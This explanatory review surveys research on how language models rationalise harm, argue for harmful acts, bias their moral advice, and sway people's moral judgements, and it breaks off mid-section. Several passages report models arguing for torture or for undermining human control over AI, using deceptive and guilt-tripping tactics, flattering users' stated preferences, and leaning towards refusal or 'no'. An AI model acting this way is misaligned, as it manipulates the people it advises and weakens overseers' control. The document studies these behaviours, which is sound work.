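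In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 2,140 social media comments that annotators had labelled as implicitly sexist, for instance because they relied on stereotypes or backhanded compliments. They asked each model to use six moral values from moral foundations theory to explain why a comment was sexist and also why it was not. All eight did both. Another model, Claude-2, declined to defend the comments.

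Several of the more capable models appealed to different values when defending a comment than when criticising it. GPT-3.5 criticised comments by appealing to care and equality, which liberals tend to stress, but defended them by appealing to proportionality, loyalty and authority, which matter more in traditional moral outlooks. Some defences denied what the comment said. For example, LLaMA-2 defended a post calling women accessories by claiming that the phrase "recognizes their value and worth as human beings". This is close to compassionate framing, since it describes an insult as respect.

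GPT-4 rated the models' arguments criticising the comments as better than their arguments defending them. Safety training may not be the reason, because Guo and colleagues ran a control experiment with comments that were not sexist, and it was again easier to explain why a comment was sexist than why it was not. Their prompts also told the models to use moral values, so the study can't show how often models moralise without being told to.

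Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced, but a newer test suggests that the basic tendency persists. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about contested political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. It changed the vocabulary of a question while keeping its substance, for example by replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants". This reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards the user's politics.

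Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that the paired terms are not always exact synonyms, so the shifts may partly reflect a difference in meaning, as human readers' responses to some of Farrow's euphemisms did. The topics are also political disputes, and supporting either side of an argument about immigration is not the same as excusing a harmful act. The mechanism still carries over to harmful acts, because a user who describes an act in flattering words has already indicated which side the model should take.

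Models may also change their reasons after they have made a choice. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared the reasoning that models wrote before deciding a moral dilemma with the explanations they gave afterwards. The earlier reasoning appealed more to rules and duties, and the later explanations more to consequences. This resembles Haidt's lawyer, who argues for a judgement already made. The difference may not show rationalisation, though, because explaining a choice may call for a different kind of text from thinking a problem through.

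### Persuading someone to do harm

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tests whether models will argue for committing a harmful act, rather than excuse one already committed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any text with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The text doesn't have to succeed, partly because it would be unethical to test arguments for terrorism on real people.

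In the test, one language model is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed to the statement, and a third judges whether each of the first model's messages attempts to persuade. The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial claims, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torture and human trafficking.

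Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On the most serious topics, GPT-4o tried in 59% of cases, but it refused every time Kowal and colleagues asked it for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training had evidently covered requests to help commit a crime much better than requests to persuade someone to commit one.

The arguments often follow Bandura's list closely. In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini gave a plain example of moral justification when it defended hitting random pedestrians with a wrench as "a necessary, albeit extreme, wake-up call" for a complacent public.

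Some newer models try to persuade more often than earlier ones, and others less often. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on three later models. The table gives the share of the gravest topics on which each model tried to persuade.

| Model | Results published | Attempts on the gravest topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
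| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | about 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | almost all |

The low scores show that a company can nearly eliminate this behaviour on the gravest topics. FAR.AI had given its earlier results to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports large reductions in the versions that followed. Google's reduction did not last. Attempt rates rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini Pro with no overall trend, so a good score for one version does not reliably predict a good score for the next.

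Progress is also much smaller on less extreme topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control only 15–20% of the time. Begmuratov (2026) partially reproduced the test with four open-weight models, which argued for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. Most harmful acts that people ask chatbots about, such as taking a parent's savings, are far less extreme than torture, so a near-zero score on torture is weak evidence of how a model would treat the son.

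Having models reason more before they answer has had mixed results. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason a lot, its rate of attempts on the most serious topics fell from about 90% to about 25%. But in the TenetBench study, switching reasoning on made two of three models more likely to break the professional code.

PersuSafety, an older benchmark from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also checks which tactics models use once they have agreed to persuade. It has 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 neutral ones. Eight models, all now outdated, tried to persuade a simulated listener in conversations of up to 15 turns. A judge model then scored each conversation from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) on each of 15 unethical tactics. Deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common.

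Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Refusal rates alone would have made it look like the safest model. The tactics scores are not fully comparable, because each model was scored only on the tasks it accepted, which differed between models. The neutral tasks provide better evidence. On these, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 when Liu and colleagues told it about the listener's weaknesses, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. So a model can manipulate people even when a safety filter would have no reason to block its goal.

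The number of turns also matters. In MoralRatBench, models sometimes refused at first but complied later. In FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, models tried to persuade less often over ten turns, as conversations drifted off topic or into flattery. The difference may arise because a user looking for an excuse can keep pressing for one, whereas FAR.AI's simulated users were opposed from the start and gave the model little reason to continue.

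### Legitimate reasons to ask

One objection to all these benchmarks is that people have good reasons to want an argument for a bad position. A debater has to argue the side she is given, a novelist needs a villain who believes he is right, and a historian may want to explain how doctors convinced themselves that killing patients was justified. Refusing all such requests would make a model less useful without making it more moral.

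In the study of sexist comments, six evaluators rated a sample of the model-written defences. They mostly found them at least somewhat helpful for understanding why somebody might not regard a comment as sexist, and had found it hard to think of such defences themselves. Guo and colleagues suggest that educators and moderators could use the defences to write replies that address what the other person believes. Some of the defences may have been right, since the original annotators had disagreed about nearly half of the comments.

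A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for resisting excuses, so researchers add acceptable control requests that it should fulfil. MoralRatBench has 40 control scenarios. In TenetBench, each of the 3,433 requests has a "benign twin" with the same setting and people but a legitimate aim. The models that broke the codes least often did so by declining the bad request while still helping with its twin.

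A control request that asks for a different text can't be used to distinguish a novelist from a dishonest manager, because both may want the same text, word for word. A better test would keep the argument fixed and vary only the reason the user gives for wanting it. Even then, a dishonest manager could claim to be writing a novel.

FAR.AI's standard test instructions describe the conversation as "a research study on persuasion", so a model that complied might have thought it was helping with legitimate research. Kowal and colleagues removed that sentence, along with another telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the most serious topics, so the research setting may explain some of its compliance, but not most of it.

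### What a model can get wrong as a judge

All these figures depend on the scoring, and a judge model makes several kinds of mistake, some of them random. Anichkov and colleagues cite work by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) in which three identical runs of a judge disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts. Moving a policy's exceptions to the top of the page, without changing their content, flipped up to 9.1% more.

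Other mistakes skew the results in one direction. A judge may apply its own standard of what is unsafe instead of the rule it was given. Anichkov and colleagues tested for this by swapping in a clause from another profession's code. If the judge was applying the clause, most violations should have disappeared, and 91.3% did. The form of an answer can also mislead a judge, for example when harmful text begins with a refusal. TenetBench guards against this by having the judge record separately whether the model refused and whether the text broke the rule.

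Models also tend to favour their own writing, which is a particular concern for PersuSafety because Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every conversation, including its own. Such a bias would presumably have improved Claude's scores, so it doesn't explain Claude's poor score for tactics. Liu and colleagues had people check the judge's work and reported that it was 92.6% accurate.

The percentage of texts a judge labels correctly can mislead when nearly all the texts are alike. If 95 out of 100 are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless is right 95% of the time but misses every harmful text. Researchers therefore report statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, with a kappa of 0.66. On the most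 serious topics, agreement fell to 77% and kappa to 0.55, although the human raters agreed with one another more on these than on most other topics. The sample deliberately included many hard cases and left out plain refusals, so the judge probably does better on ordinary answers.

Kowal and colleagues also had five models judge the same conversations. Depending on the judge, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the gravest topics ranged from 56% to 65%, or from 57% to 74% when a different model played the user. A ten-point gap between two models may therefore be due only to the choice of judge, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 is far too large to explain that way. Judges are even worse at fine distinctions. When the judge had to rate the strength of persuasion on a 100-point scale, it was hardly ever right and tended to answer 85.

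Judging the quality of moral reasoning is harder than spotting a refusal. In *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) contrast their benchmark for moral reasoning with traditional benchmarks, which often focus on outcomes in domains with objectively correct answers. A judge of moral reasoning often has no such answer to check against. Justifications are harder still to judge because an excuse can be true. A son who took his mother's savings and a son who protected his mother's savings from a fraudster could both ask for a letter telling their sister that they had spared her the worry. A judge would need to know whose name is on the account to tell the two letters apart, and one that only matched the wording to a list of techniques would mark both as rationalisations.

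## Biases in the moral advice of language models

In the benchmarks described so far, researchers asked models for a justification or told them to argue a case. A model can also make harm look acceptable without being asked to. When someone describes a problem and asks what to do, the answer depends partly on how they word the question, so a user who wants an honest opinion may get advice that favours the harmful option only because of the phrasing.

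### Doing nothing and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. In the first, a representative sample of 285 people in the United States and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered the same 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas in which weighing costs and benefits conflicts with following a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other nine set a person's own interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

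The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than people did. They leaned towards inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so respect for moral rules can't explain this bias.

For the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues registered their plan in advance and reworded the dilemmas, so that the same course of action was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put, and the people did not. (A preprint of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives 490 participants for this study and names GPT-4o as the exception.)

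An example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* shows how the advice reverses. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. The table gives the answers of two imaginary advisers, one who always favours inaction and one who always says "no".

| Question | Adviser who favours inaction | Adviser who always says "no" |
|---|---|---|
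| Do you leave the meeting to go and help? | "No", so stay | "No", so stay |
| Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | "Yes", so stay | "No", so leave |

The first question alone doesn't distinguish the two advisers. Asking both questions shows that one adviser has a consistent, if debatable, preference, while the other gives opposite advice about the same evening.

Either bias can make a harm look acceptable. If the son from the savings example asks, "Should I leave my mother's money in her name?", a model that leans towards "no" would endorse the transfer. Omission bias would protect the mother here, because it favours leaving the money alone. But if a fraudster were phoning her every week and her daughter asked whether to step in, the same bias would favour doing nothing and leave her exposed to the fraud.

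The third study, with 491 people, used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Rewording the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, 404 Media reports. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. The apparent kindness of a model's advice may therefore partly reflect a bias towards leaving things as they are.

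### Where in training the biases arise

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples or ratings so that it behaves like a helpful chatbot. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning had neither, nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from fine-tuning for chat rather than from fine-tuning in general.

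Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's responses, a common way of training chatbots, isn't enough to detect such biases. That makes sense, because someone rating a cautious "no" to one question wouldn't notice that the model also answers "no" to the reversed question unless they saw both.

The comparison covers only one family of models, and other work puts more weight on pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases more generally and concluded that they originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning then modifies them. Both findings could be true if fine-tuning strengthens tendencies that a model already had in a weak form.

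### The same dilemmas on models of 2026

Developers have since replaced all the models in the first three studies. *OMIT the Action* (October 2026) tested eight models on a wider range of moral conflicts and found omission bias in all of them, though its size varied a lot. The test presents each scenario in two wordings and counts a model as biased on that scenario only if it chooses inaction in both, so a habit of saying "no" can't inflate the result. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no reduced the bias.

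The habit of saying "no" has changed more. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas, nearly all word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, at various settings for how much the model reasons first. The tests took 1.35 million calls. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. The size of the bias is a subtraction:

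bias = (share of "approve?" questions answered "yes") − (share of "oppose?" questions answered "no")

A consistent model scores 0, because approving of something means not opposing it. A model that always says "no" scores 0 − 1 = −1, and one that always says "yes" scores +1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning, which means it almost always answered "no". By also swapping the order of the two answers in the prompt, Huang separated this score into a bias towards the word "no" (−0.70) and a bias towards whichever answer was listed last (−0.21), both unrelated to the dilemma. Letting the model reason first moved its score about 0.70 closer to zero.

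Some newer models scored close to zero on this measure but still had a bias. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning favoured whichever letter stood for agreement, with a pull of +0.42. But in a follow-up that reworded the whole question instead of changing one verb, the pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 5 had clear biases without reasoning and only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting. All 23 combinations of model and setting had at least one measurable bias of this kind, and newer models were not reliably better.

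The earlier finding that models lean towards "no" is therefore too simple for the models of 2026. The bias was also not limited to moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were also highly sensitive to formatting changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and argued that earlier conclusions about models' moral views could not be upheld.

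It is less clear how far this affects ordinary users, because chatbots usually answer in paragraphs. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, they committed to one course 97.5% of the time, and their decisions agreed well with their numerical ratings of how acceptable each course was. This is encouraging for researchers who want to know what a model favours. But the prompts asked neutrally what the model would do, so they removed the slanted question as well as the "yes" and "no". The experiment therefore didn't cover cases like that of a son who asks "Should I leave it in her name?" and gets three paragraphs back.

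### Purposes, feelings and family ties

People who ask for advice usually say what they hope to achieve, how upset everyone is and who is involved. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how such details affect the answers of 22 models. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader when nothing else will save the hostages, and added up to three kinds of detail. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, with phrases like "to prevent greater loss of life". Another described the suffering that breaking it would relieve, such as "terrified screams". The third made the people at risk close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family".

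Sauter and Schirmer asked about each scenario 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options, to keep format effects out of the results. Without the added details, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rule. The details made nearly all of the models more willing to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had kept to the rule more firmly without the details shifted about as much as the others, so a model that gives a strict answer to a bare dilemma may not do so when a sad story is added. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to the details than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive.

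A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found that added details change people's answers too. Closeness had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by emotion (10.5) and consequences (8.3), whereas the models on average responded most to consequences. A model can therefore agree with people on the plain dilemmas but disagree with them once details are added.

These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. Many people believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and for them it is a relevant new fact that the hostages are their family. The additions were also designed to favour breaking the rule, and a vivid description of the gang leader's children might well have pushed the models the other way. The study shows that models follow the details a user supplies, and the son in the savings example would mention his mother's anxiety but not her consent.

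Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, made a smaller change to situations from the same Reddit forum. They added only an emotion felt by the person telling the story, without explaining why they felt it. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became the same act done "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

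The models generally rated the act as more acceptable with positive emotions and less acceptable with negative ones. The most sensitive model, Qwen3-8B, raised its ratings by 1.21 points on average for positive emotions and lowered them by 1.15 for negative ones. Larger models shifted their ratings less, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted theirs only a little. Remorse was an exception among negative emotions, as it raised the ratings. The study's human raters showed no systematic shift.

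In a second dataset, someone claims to deserve something, and each claim has four versions. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary or a birthday, but not because his brother has died or because the speaker cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four versions, so it gave no clue as to which were reasonable. Even so, in up to 20% of cases, the emotion made the model rate the unreasonable versions as more acceptable on average than the reasonable ones.

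One of the positive emotions was compassion, and one of the templates began with "Out of", so a sentence could read much like compassionate framing. "Out of compassion, I moved my mother's savings" gives a motive as well as a mood. A motive is often relevant to how we judge a person, but much less relevant to whether the mother lost her money. The models also couldn't check whether the stated motive was true.

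### Good and bad pressure

Users also push back on models' answers. Changing an answer under pressure is sometimes right, so a test that counts every change as a failure would reward stubbornness. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore pushed models both towards and away from the answers labelled correct in the benchmark. They asked nine models factual and moral questions with two options each, then repeated the questions with a remark that experts or most people favoured one option, without explaining why.

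On factual questions, models corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure 40.2% of the time and abandoned a correct one under misleading pressure 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan divide the helpful rate by the misleading rate for each model and average the ratios, getting 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morals. A ratio of 1 means that a model yields equally to both kinds of pressure, which they call directional blindness. Asking models to reason step by step made them yield more to both kinds, while telling them to judge independently made them yield less.

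The result has a serious weakness, because before any pressure the models chose the "correct" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's first answers have no relation to the answer key, pressure towards the key and pressure away from it are both just pressure to change, so one would expect a ratio near 1. The chance-level score may also mean that the reworked questions didn't measure moral knowledge very well. Not all the models showed good judgement about facts either, since three of the nine had factual ratios below 1.

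Kim and Flanigan checked whether the models were merely unsure. Misleading pressure still overturned 41.2% of the moral answers that models gave with over 90% confidence, compared with 19.3% of the factual ones. This better supports a more modest claim, that the models gave up moral answers easily when told that somebody important disagreed. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and even among these the rates varied widely. Misleading pressure overturned 13.1% of GPT-4o's moral answers and 68.2% of GPT-4o-mini's.

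### Reasons given before and after a choice

If the wording of a question affects a model's verdict, the reasons the model gives may not be what produced that verdict. The trolley-problem study mentioned earlier, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, examined the reasons models gave in 640 scenarios where a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Models either reasoned before choosing or chose first and then explained. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types, half about consequences, such as saving more lives, and half about duties, such as treating everyone equally.

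On average, the shift from duties towards consequences was modest. About 53% of the reasons models gave before a choice were about consequences, compared with about 62% in their explanations afterwards. The study reports this as the share of reasons about consequences minus the share about duties, which was 0.052 before the choice and 0.230 afterwards.

When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first also favoured the larger group more strongly, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always saving it, compared with 0.64 for models that chose first. The models that chose first therefore saved fewer people, even though they talked more about consequences. Their stated reasons were also a poorer guide to their choices.

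Reasons that a model writes after its choice resemble rationalisations in that the model can't have used them to reach that choice. There is weaker evidence that they are meant to make the choice look acceptable, as rationalisations are. Reasons about consequences include how long someone has left to live and what they might contribute to society. If a model saves one doctor instead of five criminals because it has learned to associate doctors with social value, "future contribution" might be a fairly honest explanation. The reasons written before and after choosing also accompany different decisions, which may account for some of the difference between them. And the reasoning a model writes before choosing isn't necessarily the real basis for its choice.

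A better test is whether a model would defend the opposite conclusion just as readily if the user preferred it. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke et al., 2026), mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports a test of this kind using 48,000 simulated conversations. The conversations covered 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, such as whether to expose unethical practices at a resort where one is staying. In some conversations, the simulated user said early on "I think I should" or "I think I should not", while the facts and the arguments on each side stayed the same.

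GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the user's view by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it". In individual cases the shift reached 75%. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. Once told which option the user preferred, the models also used more language that justified it, most of all in their next reply. The models that moved most used more of this language. In one case the judge model identified language designed to let the user go ahead with a "clear conscience". Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, because the model adapts both its verdict and its reasons to the user.

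This is closer to rationalisation than the trolley results are, because the user chose the conclusion before the model gave reasons for it. But the average effect is small, and when a question has no clear answer, an adviser may reasonably give some weight to the asker's own view of what is right.

The order in which a user presents arguments can also bias a model's advice. When the user gave one argument for the act and one against in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one. Swapping the order reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The average effect of order was not significant when both arguments came in a single message. A son who sends his mother's objections first and his own reasons in a later message might therefore get more sympathetic advice than if he sent them in the reverse order.

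Tennant and colleagues propose this kind of consistency as a general standard, which they call normative robustness. A model should change its advice when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when only the presentation changes. They compare a model that fails to one that gets 3 + 1 right and 1 + 3 wrong, because in both cases people can see there is a fault without reading the model's working. Researchers can therefore test moral advice without first agreeing on the right answers. Models passed part of the test. Chat about the weather did not affect their judgements, and they mostly responded to relevant new facts.

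Steadiness also has drawbacks. In dilemmas written for AI systems rather than people, Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed its judgement when it received a good new reason to act. The standard also measures only consistency, so a model that always told the son to take the money, however he phrased the question, would pass that part of the test.

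## Experiments with single pieces of moral advice from a chatbot

Biased advice does harm only if people take it. To test whether they do, researchers show people one piece of moral advice, ask them to judge a case, and compare their judgements with those of people who read different advice or none. If the advice makes a difference, it may be because readers were convinced, which requires them to pay attention to the justification, weigh its reasons and find them good. Or they may have deferred, adopting the verdict because the adviser gave it, in which case they may not have needed a justification, clever or otherwise.

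### ChatGPT's contradictory answers

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed one answer to each of 1,851 US residents. Each participant then judged either the usual "switch" version of the trolley problem or the "bridge" version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger onto the track. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

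The advice influenced judgements in both versions, and naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. Most people normally condemn pushing the stranger, but most of those who read advice in favour approved of it. A later paper by the same team, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports that when the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing him after reading advice in favour, and 25% after reading advice against.

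Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. They could all be right, because a gap between 63% and 25% can arise if the advice changes the mind of about one reader in five. The judgements that participants said they would have made without the advice are stronger evidence that some were mistaken. The advice was assigned at random, so accurate answers would have been much the same in both groups. Instead, the answers differed about as much as the real judgements did in nearly every comparison. Fewer participants (67%) thought that the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

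The analysis covers only the 767 people (41%) who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Less attentive readers may be more typical of people glancing at a chatbot's answer, and the advice could have influenced them less. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice in favour, the advice against or both influenced people.

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) compared people in Japan who received advice with people who did not. Without advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Advice credited to ChatGPT or to an expert shifted judgements about diverting the trolley but made no significant difference to judgements about pushing. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence. The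 comparison is less reliable because the 111 people without advice had taken part in a separate, earlier survey. Still, the results leave it uncertain how far advice can shift judgements that people feel strongly about.

### Removing the reasons

ChatGPT's answers contained both a recommendation and an argument for it. In May 2023 the team ran a preregistered follow-up to separate their effects, which also appeared in a journal in 2026, as *Justification optional*. They used only the bridge version, with one answer for pushing the stranger and one against, and deleted the argument for half the readers. The results cover 1,269 people who correctly answered the same two questions about the adviser and the advice. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

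| Supposed adviser | Recommendation | Advice with reasons | Advice without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

None of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant, and in three of the four rows the advice worked slightly better without an argument. Readers had noticed the arguments, since they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with one (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29), but they didn't follow it more often.

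The bridge dilemma may be a special case, though. Any reader can see that five lives are at stake against one, and that throwing a man off a bridge is wrong. Readers still had both reasons in mind when ChatGPT's sentences were deleted.

Krügel and colleagues also looked for signs of rationalisation. Among people who followed the reasoned advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible (4.31) than those who believed it came from a moral advisor (3.79), although the text was identical. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the other group gave the advisor. The researchers conclude that people who had followed a machine with no moral standing persuaded themselves afterwards that its argument was good.

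That could be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. People who doubt ChatGPT's authority may follow its advice only when they find it plausible. Those who follow it would then give higher ratings without having rationalised anything. The researchers answer that this would require random assignment to have failed. But random assignment makes the full groups comparable, not the subsets who chose to follow the advice.

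### Everyday choices and a live chatbot

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *Cognition*) reports three studies in the UK. They used dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than dilemmas people rarely bring to a chatbot, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find that you could get $300 online.

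In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. In one dilemma, the altruistic advice was to keep a promise to an uncle. The egoistic advice was to take a better price, and it included a brief denial of injury: "your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move". Some participants believed the advice came from GPT-4o, and others believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious philosopher with a PhD. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from the egoistic option to the altruistic one.

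Readers of egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than readers of altruistic advice did. Readers rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, and also as more trustworthy when he gave altruistic advice, but his advice influenced them no more than the AI's did.

In the second study, 490 people judged a dilemma, then asked "AdviceAI" questions of their own to get a sense of how good its advice was. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one person asked about lazy teammates, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version at −33 and the useful version at 38. Everyone then returned to their original dilemma, read a sensible piece of advice from the first study that was attributed to AdviceAI,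 and judged the dilemma again.

AdviceAI's track record made no significant difference. In Landes and colleagues' statistical model, egoistic advice moved people about 18 points towards the egoistic option whether AdviceAI had previously been useful or absurd. Altruistic advice moved them less, by about 6 points when AdviceAI had been useful and 11 when it had been absurd. The researchers used only the laptop dilemma and one about a used car, which they had picked from the three where AI advice had clearly worked in the first study, so these figures are not typical for moral advice.

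In the third study, the helpful AdviceAI recommended the egoistic option to all 663 participants. One group got the reasons from the earlier studies. Another got no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the advice a similar length. The rest got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice without reasons. The average answer across those two groups moved about 8 points towards the egoistic option. The group given no reasons moved 7 points, which implies that the group given good reasons moved roughly 10, so good reasons may have a small effect that the study could not detect. Advice with absurd reasons backfired, moving people 7 points towards keeping the promise, although the researchers had not predicted this and treat it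 with caution.

As in the bridge experiment, the advice "without reasons" still contained some reasoning, since it recommended selling "for more money" and then repeated both prices. None of the three studies included people who judged twice without advice, so some of the change in judgements could come from being asked again. Being asked again can't explain all of the change, because readers of egoistic and altruistic advice shifted their judgements in opposite directions.

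### A laboratory study in which reasons helped

One recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, assigned 165 people to four groups and gave each person 18 moral dilemmas to answer. One group answered after hearing the unanimous opinion of six actors on a video call. Two groups heard a robotic voice that they took for an AI. The voice gave one of these groups only an answer, and gave the other an answer with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The fourth group had no outside influence. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that most people would reject.

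The voice was considerably more influential when it gave reasons (*d* = 0.80), and about as influential as the six people. In the group with actors, 56% of the answers that participants spoke aloud differed from those they wrote down privately, compared with under 3% in either AI group. Participants in the group with actors were going along with the crowd in public, while those who heard the AI apparently meant what they said.

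This study had about 40 people in each group, so it is weaker evidence than the larger studies. Its main measure is also hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the distance from reference answers given by people with no outside influence, yet they count closeness to those answers as conformity to the AI.

If the result is sound, the interviews afterwards may explain it. People who heard answers without reasons often put the disagreement down to the machine being "soulless" or not yet fully trained. An unexplained answer that goes against common opinion may look like an error, and a reason can make it look deliberate. That would fit with the laptop dilemma, where absurd reasons backfired, since in both cases people discounted advice that seemed faulty. It doesn't fit so well with the bridge experiment, where a recommendation to push the stranger went against common opinion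 and still influenced people without giving a reason.

### High ratings and changed judgements

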